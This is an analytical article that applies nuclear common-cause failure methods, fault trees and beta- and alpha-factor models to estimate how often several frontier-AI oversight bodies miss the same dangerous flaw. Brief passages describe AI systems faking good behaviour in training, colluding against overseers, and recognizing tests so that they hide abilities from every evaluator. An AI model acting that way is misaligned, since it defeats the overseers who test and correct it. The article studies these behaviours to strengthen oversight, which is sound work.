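# Common-cause failure analysis applied to layers of AI governance

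## Why several overseers can fail together

Common-cause failure analysis, a branch of reliability engineering, estimates how often the backup parts of a system fail together for a shared reason. Nuclear engineers developed it in the 1970s for pumps, valves and emergency generators, which power plants install in multiples so that one breakdown does no harm. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, now has a similar arrangement. Developers' own safety staff, outside evaluators, government institutes, auditors and regulators all look for dangerous systems and practices, partly in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

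Suppose three overseers each miss one danger in five. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same danger with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about 8 dangers in 1,000 get past all of them. If they always miss the same dangers, 200 in 1,000 get past, and the second and third overseers catch nothing the first one missed.

Engineers call an arrangement like this redundancy: more than one unit can do the job, and any one of them is enough. The multiplication that gives 0.8% also needs statistical independence. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Where that fails, the correct calculation for bodies A, B and C is

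P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B both missed).

Suppose A, B and C each miss 20% of dangerous flaws, but B misses half of those that A missed, and C misses 80% of those that both A and B missed. The share that all three miss, called the joint miss rate, is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, ten times the 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 expected if their misses were independent. Dependence can also lower the joint miss rate, which falls to zero if the bodies specialize so that no flaw escapes all three. Individual miss rates of 20% are therefore compatible with any joint rate from 0 to 20%, and better data on each body separately would not show where in that range the group falls.

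### One procedure, two valves

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more redundant units fail in the same period because of one shared cause. Two valves can also break in the same month for unrelated reasons, but a calculation that assumes independent failures already allows for that.

*Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, 1998), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide (NUREG/CR-5485), uses an example with two relief valves, which are meant to open when pressure climbs too high. One wrong calibration procedure disables both valves, so neither opens.

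This accident has a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a unit failed, whose removal would prevent a repeat. Here it is the error in the procedure. The coupling factor is a feature the units share that exposes them to the same root cause. Here it is the use of one procedure on both valves. If each valve had its own independently written procedure, the error would disable only one valve and the other would still open. Correcting the shared procedure would make both valves work, but they would remain coupled, and the next error in that procedure would disable both again.

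The distinction between root cause and coupling factor matters because an error can be corrected only after someone has found it, while separating the overseers' procedures gives some protection against errors nobody has found yet. Overseers of a new technology have most reason to worry about these undiscovered errors. Suppose a developer's safety team and an outside evaluator both run the same published test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, and the test omits a whole class of compounds. The omission is the root cause and the shared test is the coupling factor. Adding the missing compounds to the test fixes only this gap. Having the evaluator write its own test would also guard against other gaps, provided the new test does not omit the same things.

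### Origins in nuclear engineering

Common-cause analysis developed within probabilistic risk assessment, a method that examines both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. Bartel's history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), describes an early attempt at the Hanford weapons reactors in 1953. The director of statistics at General Electric, which ran the site, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each one, and combining the results into a probability. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure, the failure data did not suit the statistical method, and its statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics.

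The first full-scope assessment came more than twenty years later, in October 1975, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A team of more than 50 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study devoted an appendix to "common mode failures", an older name for much the same problem. Most reliability analyses of redundant systems still left such failures out, as Apostolakis (1975) observed in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*. In the same year Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a way to include dependence in a calculation with a single number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes that fail the whole group.

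The new method was poorly received. By the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own account, critics attacked the 1975 study so harshly that the commissioners disavowed its executive summary, and only a major reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, kept it from becoming irrelevant.

Good estimates of dependence took longer still, because joint failures are rare and a single country's plants often produce too few of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a database of such events from American plants and published parameter estimates from it in the late 1990s. Several countries also began to pool their records. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025) dates the start of that exchange to 1994 and its formal approval by the agency's safety committee to 1997; the ninth phase of the project ends in December 2026. Engineers had a formula for dependence some two decades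 before they had much data to put into it. AI oversight is at that earlier stage, with formulas available but no comparable record of joint misses to use in them.

### Who oversees frontier AI, and what counts as a miss

Here, an oversight body is any organization or unit meant to notice a dangerous AI system or practice and report or act on it. As of December 2026, there are five main kinds. The misses in the right-hand column are invented examples.

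| Kind of body | Example | What a miss could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The safety researchers at Google DeepMind | The team clears a model that behaves well only while under test |
| Outside evaluator | METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do | The tests put a dangerous ability well below its true level |
| Government institute | The UK's AI Security Institute | Testers do not find an easy way around a model's safeguards |
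| Auditor | Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system | The auditor passes a company that ignores its own safety procedure |
| Regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | Officials accept a risk assessment that leaves out a serious danger |

Overseers do different work, and they are redundant only where their work overlaps. An auditor who reads a company's procedures and an evaluator who probes its model may never be able to catch the same flaw. An overseer therefore counts as having missed a dangerous flaw only if the flaw was within its reach and it did not report the flaw in time.

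Under this definition, an overseer that stays silent about a safe system has not missed anything. An auditor who can see only paperwork does not miss a fault that appears only in the model's behavior. That fault is a gap in coverage, which may be just as dangerous but needs a different remedy. A report that arrives after the harm does count as a miss. If an overseer reports a danger in time and nobody with the power to stop it does so, the overseer detected the danger but the response failed.

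Reliability engineers commonly count failures either per demand or per hour of running, and counting per demand fits oversight much better. For example, they count a standby generator's failure per demand if it doesn't start when the plant loses power, and per hour of running if it starts and then breaks down. A miss by an overseer resembles the failure to start, because each dangerous flaw is a demand on the body to report it. Counting misses per year would mix up how often dangerous flaws arise with how well the body catches them, so a poor overseer would look excellent in a year with few such flaws.

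The comparison is limited because nobody knows how many demands an oversight body has faced. A plant operator can order test starts and count both the demands and the generator's failures, but a flaw that an oversight body misses usually leaves no trace until it does damage or somebody else finds it. If a body has reported eight dangerous flaws, the same reports are consistent with a miss rate of 20%, if ten flaws were present and within its reach, or 60%, if twenty were.

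Some specialists doubt more generally that nuclear methods carry over to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art methods. They argue that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood components, but much less so for a general-purpose system working in an open-ended environment, whose errors may be hard to see in its outputs.

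The objection is strong against any attempt to compute the total probability of an AI catastrophe. It is weaker against estimates of how often several checkers miss the same flaw, which do not require a complete list of the ways AI can cause harm. It still applies, though, because a joint miss rate is always a rate over some population of flaws, and a rate measured on familiar flaws may be a poor guide to new ones.

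### Shared failures among alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines shared failure among alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. It starts from defense in depth, which layers protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause an accident. The paper considers ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, which is ten times the failure probability of a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

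To find out which of these worlds is closer to ours, Dung and Mai set seven techniques against seven failure modes. A failure mode, in their usage, is a condition under which a technique has more than a negligible chance of failing to keep a system safe. They looked for general conditions that could defeat very different techniques:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, often a loss of performance;
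- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to fake good behavior;
- AI systems collude with one another against their overseers;
- training on some narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging a piece of work turns out to be not much easier than producing it;
- models carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

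For each pairing they argued from the literature whether the condition would undermine the technique, and marked the answer as yes, no or unclear.

Failure modes overlap most clearly among the techniques that are easiest to adopt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. A second technique gets the ratings from another AI, which follows written principles. In a third, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three share almost all their failure modes because they all rely on the same standard training pipeline and on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. In the terms used for the relief valves, the pipeline is a coupling factor. A developer who combines all three techniques may get little more protection than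 a single one would give against a model that learned to deceive early.

Some other pairs look better, such as representation engineering and debate. Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. It might fail on a model that learned early to deceive. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose such a model. The two debaters might collude, but collusion does not affect representation engineering. Dung and Mai judge that the combination would prevent almost all the failure modes on their list, if developers can make the two work together. They also conclude that research funders should consider when a technique fails, because one that fails in unusual conditions can be worth more than a somewhat more reliable one that fails under the same conditions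 as the others.

Two further proposals avoid many of the shared problems. In iterated amplification, a human breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can solve, then trains a stronger AI on the result. Scientist AI would be a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to use neither because of their high cost. Every technique except Scientist AI is prone to dangerous generalization from alignment training.

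The table's entries are reasoned judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say neither of their lists is exhaustive. The judgments are not always consistent within the paper. For example, the text counts extreme capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the summary table marks it as unclear. Two techniques that share a failure mode can fail under the same condition, but the table does not show how likely that condition is or how often both would fail if it occurred, so readers cannot compute a joint failure rate from it.

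Dung and Mai also study only methods that make a model safer through training and design. They expressly exclude safety evaluations, monitoring and governance controls, where oversight bodies do their work. They attribute the overlap to a common pipeline and a common assumption, which suggests looking for similar common factors among evaluators, institutes and auditors. The study does not show whether METR and the AI Security Institute tend to miss the same flaws. Answering that would require records of what each found and failed to find in the same models.

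## Drawing AI oversight as a fault tree

Even without records of joint misses, analysts can work out which combinations of failures would keep every overseer from raising an alarm. Engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into smaller failures joined by AND and OR gates. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a teaching text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stress that the tree is a qualitative model. It shows which combinations are dangerous before anyone assigns them probabilities.

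### Choosing the event and the boundaries

Each fault tree shows how one unwanted event, called the top event, could happen. A top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific shows too little of the system. Analysts of the Minuteman missile got an overview of the whole weapon from only three trees, including one for accidental ignition of the motor. "AI causes a catastrophe" would be too general. A workable top event for oversight is that a developer releases a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and no oversight body reports this ability before the release.

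Vesely and colleagues ask analysts to state exactly what each fault is and when it occurs. Here, "can break into" could mean that the model succeeds in at least half its attempts on an agreed set of test networks. The time window runs from the end of training to the day of release. "Reports" means that the body tells somebody with the power to delay the release. A failure to respond to that report needs a separate branch.

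The tree covers three bodies that can test the model: the developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute. It leaves out auditors who read only paperwork, and thieves who copy the model before testing ends.

Such omissions limit how far a very low result can be trusted. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an analyst who considers only failures with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and protects against them with duplicate units. The calculated probability of a double failure is then 1 in a million. But if the analyst has ignored other events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated.

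### The failures under each body

The top event requires all three bodies to stay silent, so their branches meet at an AND gate. Analysts fill in each branch by looking for immediate causes, one small step at a time. If the evaluator files no report, it either has the finding and does not pass it on, or has no finding. If it has no finding, it either misread the result of a suitable test or ran no suitable test. If it ran no suitable test, it had none, could not get access to the model, or had a mandate that did not cover the ability. An analyst who jumped from "no report" to "no access" would miss the ways a body with full access can fail.

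Each body therefore has five failures under an OR gate:

| Symbol | Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| M | No mandate | The body's remit does not cover computer intrusion |
| A | No access | The final model reaches the body too late for testing, or never |
| T | No suitable test | The body's test networks are too unlike real ones |
| R | Wrong reading of the result | A broken software tool stops the model, and testers conclude that it lacks the ability |
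| P | Finding not passed on | A confidentiality agreement keeps the result from anyone who could delay the release |

The first two have real counterparts. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the mandate of the UK's AI Security Institute shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety toward national security. The institute cannot compel disclosure, and if a developer declines to give it a model before release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public.

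Lack of mandate and lack of access are gaps in coverage rather than misses. The tree includes them because its top event is silence for any reason. Any estimate of a joint miss rate based on the tree must exclude them.

### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. Take away any one of them and the rest no longer suffice. Analysts can find these sets by writing the tree as algebra, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. Let S1, S2 and S3 stand for the silence of the safety team, the evaluator and the institute:

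S1 = M1 + A1 + T1 + R1 + P1

S2 = M2 + A2 + T2 + R2 + P2

S3 = M3 + A3 + T3 + R3 + P3

Top event = S1 · S2 · S3

Multiplying out the three brackets gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 triples, each with one failure from each body. In T1 · R2 · P3, for example, the safety team has no suitable test, the evaluator misreads its result, and the institute finds the ability but does not pass the finding on. No triple contains another, so all 125 are minimal. No single failure or pair of failures can cause the top event.

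This tree treats the three access failures as separate events. Suppose instead that the same managers at the developer decide whether anyone, including their own safety team, gets the final model before release. They might class it as a minor update and send it to nobody. Call that decision D, and put it in place of A1, A2 and A3:

Top event = (D + M1 + T1 + R1 + P1) · (D + M2 + T2 + R2 + P2) · (D + M3 + T3 + R3 + P3)

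Two rules simplify the result. D · D equals D, because naming an event twice adds nothing. D + D · X also equals D, because D is already enough without X. Of the 125 products, 61 contain D, and all of them reduce to D alone:

Top event = D + 64 triples of the other failures

The shared decision has become a cut set of size one. Vesely and colleagues show the same pattern with two pumps that feed a reactor through one valve. The water stops if both pumps fail, or if the valve alone fails closed.

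Invented numbers show how much this matters. Let each body stay silent in 20% of cases, with lack of access accounting for 4 of those 20 percentage points. If everything is independent, all three stay silent in 0.8% of cases. Now let D cause all the access failures, and let the bodies act independently whenever they do get access. Each is then silent in 16 of the 96 cases with access, or one in six, so the joint rate is

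0.04 + 0.96 × (1/6)³ = 0.044, or 4.4%.

The joint failure rate is more than five times higher, although no individual body has become less reliable. D accounts for nine tenths of that rate. Adding more bodies that depend on the same managers could never bring it below 4%.

One remedy is to let the safety team reach the model through the company's own systems without those managers' consent. D alone is then no longer a cut set. It must coincide with one of the team's five failures, which leaves five cut sets of size two and 80 of size three. A legal right of access for the institute alone would have the same effect, provided the developer could not refuse or delay it.

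### Known dependencies and the remainder

Analysts can draw D because they know about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) advises them to draw specific dependencies whenever possible. Common-cause parameters, such as the beta factor, then cover only dependencies that seem significant but whose mechanisms the tree does not show.

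At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, for example, analysts found that steam could disable all three pumping lines of a backup water system. Electric motors drove two of the pumps and a steam turbine drove the third, but this difference gave no protection against the steam. The analysts added this failure to the tree as a separate event.

The tree should also include cascades, in which one failure causes another. If the institute reads the evaluator's report but runs no test of its own, the evaluator's misreading, R2, appears under both the institute's gate and the evaluator's. R2 and any one failure by the safety team are then together enough to cause the top event.

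Analysts can count the same dependency twice if they draw it in the tree and also include it in the common-cause parameter. In a hypothetical record of 200 releases of models with dangerous abilities, a shared cause made all three bodies fail in 10. The developer had withheld access in 8 of those cases, and the bodies had used the same faulty test in the other 2. The tree already includes withheld access as event D, with probability 8/200 = 4%. The common-cause parameter should cover only the other two cases, or 1%, so that the total of 5% matches the record. Analysts who fit the parameter to all 10 cases get 4% + 5% = 9%.

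The opposite mistake, which gives a total of 1%, is just as easy to make. The people preparing the data may remove the access cases because they expect the tree to cover them, while the people drawing the tree leave out D because they expect the parameter to cover it.

The IAEA also asks for a clear boundary around each component, so that analysts know whether its failure data include failures of supporting equipment. An evaluator's record needs a clear boundary for the same reason. If the 20% includes cases in which the evaluator had no access, a tree that adds lack of access separately also overstates how often the evaluator stays silent.

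### The three phases of an analysis

The 1998 guide that supplied the relief-valve example, NUREG/CR-5485, has three phases: screening, qualitative analysis and quantitative analysis.

In screening, analysts draw the tree and identify common-cause groups, which are sets of units they model as able to fail together. They look for similar designs, manufacturers, locations and maintenance procedures. They usually treat fully diverse components as safe from common causes, but the IAEA warns them to check for identical parts inside. For AI oversight, screening would produce a short list of groups. An evaluator and an institute with different staff and legal powers would still form a group if both ran the same test software, such as Inspect, which the UK institute has released as open source. An overly broad list is also harmful. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff have discussed revising the guidance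 on grouping, partly because uncertainty about it can make common-cause failures look more likely than they are.

Screening can also use rough numbers. The IAEA suggests a presumably conservative beta factor of 0.1 to see whether a group matters. If each of three bodies is silent 20% of the time, shared causes would silence all three 2% of the time. That is more than double the 0.8% expected from independence, so the group stays in the analysis. But 0.1 is a value for hardware, and nothing shows that it is conservative for people who read the same research and use the same tests. A cautious analyst of oversight would start much higher.

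In the qualitative phase, analysts study past events to work out how each group could fail together, and list root causes, coupling factors and defenses. For AI oversight, one entry could be the shared chemistry test with its missing compounds, with a separately written test as the defense. This phase needs no failure rates, so overseers could begin it now. The work is slow, and the IAEA found hardly any full nuclear assessments that had applied in-depth qualitative screening to many groups of components. But AI oversight has far fewer units to compare. Six bodies form only 15 pairs, so a small team could examine them all.

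In the quantitative phase, analysts choose a model for the remaining dependence, estimate its parameters from data, add common-cause events to the tree and test how far the answer depends on their assumptions. For AI oversight, this would produce a range for the joint miss rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, where data on a new risk are scarce. Bands that wide would be of little use here, because they would make complete dependence hard to distinguish from independence. For three bodies that each miss 20%, the joint miss rate under complete dependence is only 25 times the rate under independence.

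### Where the analogy strains

An oversight body has no clear boundary, unlike a pump, which has a casing and a parts list. The developer's safety team works for the managers who make decision D, so analysts could reasonably place that decision inside or outside the team. Boundaries also change over time. If a tree was drawn before one of the UK institute's changes of mandate, the failures it listed for the institute might have been wrong a few months later.

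An oversight body can also fail partially, and Vesely and colleagues note that even a valve that opens partway is hard to model. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into 40% of the test networks, when careful testing would have shown 60%. The evaluator has missed the ability under the top event's 50% threshold, but readers of its report would still have had a serious warning. Analysts can choose another threshold or draw several trees, but the joint miss rate then depends partly on that choice.

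Wisakanto and colleagues object more broadly that fault trees map discrete failures of components, while AI systems can create failure paths that nobody has drawn. They compare applying fault trees to AI to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The objection applies most directly to a tree of the AI system itself. In the oversight tree, the components are organizations, but the model can still cause one of their failures, the wrong reading. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, frontier models can already recognize tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. If a model hides an ability from all three bodies in this way, its concealment is another cut set of size one. Analysts can now add that event to the tree, but they can't add a trick that no model has yet used.

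Unlike pumps, overseers also respond to one another. An evaluator that knows the institute will test for network intrusion may spend its time on something else, or it may test harder for fear of missing what the institute finds. Engineers can handle some of this by redefining the events under an AND gate, so that the second event is "B fails, given that A has failed". But an overseer's failure rate can also depend on whether another overseer exists, even when that other overseer does its job. Adding a fourth body could therefore change the failure rates of the other three, and analysts would have to estimate them again.

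## The beta-factor and alpha-factor models, and what each added body contributes

The simplest way to allow for the dependencies that a fault tree leaves out is Fleming's beta factor, β.

Let Q be the probability that a body misses a dangerous flaw within its reach, and suppose that Q is the same for every body in a common-cause group. The beta-factor model splits it in two:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The part (1 − β)Q covers a body's own misses, which the model treats as independent from one body to the next. The part βQ covers shared causes, each of which defeats every body in the group. All n bodies therefore miss a flaw either because a shared cause defeats them together or because each happens to miss it separately:

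P(all n miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each body misses 20% of dangerous flaws and that 30% of those misses come from shared causes. Then βQ is 0.06 and (1 − β)Q is 0.14, so two bodies both miss a flaw with probability 0.06 + 0.14² ≈ 0.080.

| Bodies | Joint miss rate, β = 0.3 | Joint miss rate if independent | Extra flaws per 1,000 that the last body catches, β = 0.3 |
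|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | – |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.0016 | 2 |

The second body is well worth having even with this much dependence. The third adds far less, and the fourth adds hardly anything. Any number of bodies after the fourth would together catch less than one more flaw in 1,000.

### The floor

As n grows, the second term of the formula shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same, so the joint miss rate can never fall below βQ, which is 6% here. The decision D in the fault tree had the same effect, with a β of 0.2 and a floor of 4%.

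A β of only 0.02 would raise the calculated rate at which Dung and Mai's ten alignment techniques fail together from a very optimistic once in ten billion cases to about once in 500.

Lowering β can reduce the joint miss rate more than adding bodies. If the two bodies in the example cut β from 0.3 to 0.15, their joint miss rate falls to 0.03 + 0.17² = 0.059, slightly lower than any number of bodies could achieve at β = 0.3. Making each body more reliable also helps less than it would if the bodies failed independently. If three independent bodies halve their miss rates from 20% to 10%, their joint miss rate falls by a factor of eight. With β fixed at 0.3, it falls only by about half, from 6.3% to 3.0%.

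But β is a ratio, so it can rise even when the bodies share no more causes of failure than before. Suppose the bodies halve their separate misses, from 14% to 7%, and do nothing about the shared ones. Each body now misses 13%, and β rises from 0.30 to 0.46. Anyone comparing groups of overseers should therefore look at βQ as well as β.

### Checking the approximation

The formula adds the probabilities of two events that can both happen. Engineers do this when the events are so rare that the overlap is negligible, but misses are not rare at a rate of 20%. Subtracting the overlap gives the exact probability that at least one of the events happens, which for two bodies is 0.06 + 0.0196 − 0.06 × 0.0196 = 0.078.

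That correction is incomplete because it also lowers each body's own miss rate from 20% to 19.2%. To keep the rate at 20%, the separate part must rise from 0.14 to 0.14/0.94 = 0.149. The joint miss rates for two, three and four bodies are then 0.081, 0.063 and 0.060, almost the same as in the table.

The approximation gets worse for weaker overseers. If two bodies each miss 60% of flaws and β is 0.5, the simple formula gives a 0.39 probability that both miss a given flaw, while the exact calculation gives 0.43.

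### When a cause defeats only some of the bodies

With two bodies, any shared cause of failure defeats both. With three, a shared cause may defeat only two, which the beta-factor model can't represent. An analyst using the model must either count such an event as a failure of all three, which overstates the risk that all three fail, or count it as two separate failures, which understates the dependence between the bodies.

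Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found that the original model predicts the reliability of pairs well but underestimates that of larger groups. Of the 20 versions they identified in use across several industries, nine estimate β from failure records, nine estimate it from experts' scoring of a system's defenses, and two are hybrids. Among the nine that use failure records, they rated only the multiple Greek letter model as giving its better results for groups of two, three and four.

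The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds a parameter for each further unit. For a group of three:

- β is the probability that a cause which fails a given unit also fails at least one other;
- γ is the probability that a cause which fails at least two units fails the third as well.

Write Q₁ for the probability of a cause that defeats one particular body alone, Q₂ for one that defeats a particular pair and spares the third body, and Q₃ for one that defeats all three. Then:

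Q₁ = (1 − β)Q

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q

Q₃ = βγQ

The half appears because each body belongs to two pairs. All three bodies can miss a flaw through one cause common to all, a pair's shared cause plus a separate miss, three separate misses, or two pairs' causes that overlap:

P(all three miss) ≈ Q₃ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₁³ + 3Q₂²

When γ = 1, every shared cause defeats all three bodies, and the result is the beta-factor model's 0.063. With the same Q of 0.2 and β of 0.3, the result is 0.040 when γ = 0.5 and 0.018 when γ = 0. The floor falls from 6% to 3% to zero. The early flattening in the table therefore comes partly from the simplest model's assumption that every shared cause defeats every body. A third or fourth body lowers the floor if it is not vulnerable to some of the causes that defeat the others.

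### The alpha-factor model

Failure records list events, such as one pump failing in March and two failing together in June, but do not directly give the conditional probabilities β and γ. The alpha-factor model uses counts of these events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate as αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ), where m is the number of units in the group and nₖ is the number of failure events that involved exactly k of them.

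To convert these fractions into probabilities, analysts have to know how the plant tests its equipment. In simultaneous testing, technicians test all the units together. In staggered testing, they test one unit at a time at intervals, and check the others as soon as one fails. The probability of an event that fails one particular set of k units, and no others, is:

Simultaneous: Qₖ = [k / C(m−1, k−1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q

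Staggered: Qₖ = [1 / C(m−1, k−1)] × αₖ × Q

Here C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose a unit's k − 1 partners from the other m − 1 units, and αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ is the average number of units that fail per event.

The two formulas differ because staggered tests give a shared fault more chances to be detected. A fault in three units has one chance per round of simultaneous tests, but three per round of staggered tests. If both schedules produce the same number of triple failures, the probability of a triple failure on any one demand must be lower under the staggered schedule.

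An invented record lists 100 miss events among three bodies. In 80 events one body missed a flaw alone, in 12 a shared cause made exactly two bodies miss a flaw, and in 8 a shared cause made all three miss one. Each body misses 20% of flaws overall.

| Reading of the record | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.125 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Staggered | 0.160 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

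The two formulas give answers that differ by nearly a factor of two. The simultaneous version usually fits oversight better, because several bodies examine the same model in the weeks before its release. The staggered version would suit a regime in which one body reviews a developer each quarter and the others immediately check for anything that body is found to have missed.

A harder problem is deciding which joint misses had a shared cause. If a pump fails once in 1,000 starts, two independent pumps fail together once in a million, so analysts can safely suspect a common cause whenever both fail. Two independent overseers that each miss 20% of flaws will both miss 4% by coincidence. An analyst who blamed all those joint misses on shared causes would estimate β at 0.2 when the true value is zero, and would predict a joint miss rate of 6.6% instead of 4%. Some flaws are also harder for everyone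 to find, which can lead to joint misses even when the bodies share no defect. Analysts therefore need to find out why each body missed a flaw, as well as count the joint misses.

### Values from nuclear plants

American nuclear analysts start from a generic prior, an estimate pooled across many kinds of equipment, and update it with failure records for the component they are studying. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) compares the earlier prior with its replacement.

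| Failure event | Mean share of events, 1991–2005 data | Mean share of events, 1997–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Both units of a pair | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Exactly two of three | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| All three of three | 0.0087 | 0.0047 |
| All four of four | 0.0046 | 0.0025 |

These are shares of failure events, not of demands. About 2% of the events in which at least one pump in a pair fails involve both pumps, which doesn't mean that the pair fails on 2% of starts. For a pair, that share corresponds to a β of about 0.02 under staggered testing and 0.04 under simultaneous testing. In groups of three, only about a quarter of the shared failures involve all three units, so the beta-factor model overestimates how often all three fail together.

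Nuclear guidance also offers screening factors of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07 for systems of two, three and four units in which only one unit has to work. The factor falls as the group grows because a cause is less likely to reach every unit, but it falls slowly.

The same beta factor can make shared causes dominate the failures of a pair of pumps but look like a minor correction for a pair of overseers. If each pump fails once in 1,000 starts, a factor of 0.1 puts the probability of both failing from a shared cause at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in a million expected from coincidence. If each overseer misses 20% of cases, the same factor puts shared-cause misses at 2%, half the 4% expected from coincidence.

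### Why these values do not transfer

The values differ considerably even between parts of the same plant. Ma and colleagues report that prior means for pumps and generators are about 40–70% lower than the generic ones, while those for valves are 20–100% higher. Values for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the generic ones. Priors also differ by cause, with those for environmental causes two to three times the generic ones and those for human causes up to 25% lower. Specialists now prefer priors specific to each type of component, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next update will use them. Since a value for pumps is a poor guide to strainers, there is little reason to expect it to apply to evaluators.

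Analysts also hesitate to extend the numbers from one reactor to its neighbor. The data come from single reactor units, and shared causes are probably weaker between units, so the same values might overstate the risk. Digital control systems are in some ways closer to AI oversight because redundant channels can run the same software. For these systems, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still lists common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges.

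The estimates also depend on judgment. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe how two analysts code each event, a risk analyst reviews the results, and outside experts review them again. Even so, analysts can read the same report differently. When their records come from groups smaller than the one they are studying, they must also assume a mapping-up factor, which is roughly the probability that a cause seen in the smaller group would also have made one more unit fail. The recommended value was 0.85 until the 2003 update, which used 0.50 because 0.85 was considered very conservative. For oversight, that assumption would largely determine how much a new body appears to contribute.

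If a nuclear prior were used as a first guess, records of AI oversight would correct it slowly. The 1997–2015 prior for pairs has about the weight of 23 observed failure events, of which about half an event was a double failure. One group of emergency pumps driven by steam turbines had 64 independent failures and no joint ones between 2006 and 2020, and its estimate fell from 0.0205 to 0.0054. Another group had no failures to start on demand, so its published estimate is the prior. Now suppose two AI overseers recorded ten miss events, three of them joint misses with a shared cause. The updated estimate would be 0.11, about a third of the observed share, so the nuclear prior would make the overseers look more independent than they do in their own record.

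### From β = 0.02 to β = 0.8

Analysts without a trustworthy value for β can still calculate how much the answer depends on it. In the table below, each body misses 20% of flaws, and every shared cause defeats the whole group.

| β | Two bodies | Three bodies | Four bodies | Extra flaws per 1,000 that the third body catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 27 |
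| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 2 |

For three bodies, the joint miss rate in the bottom row is about 14 times that in the top row, although each body's individual miss rate is the same in every row. At 0.02, roughly the nuclear value for a pair, even a fourth body halves the number of flaws that get through. At 0.8, a second body helps a little and a third adds almost nothing.

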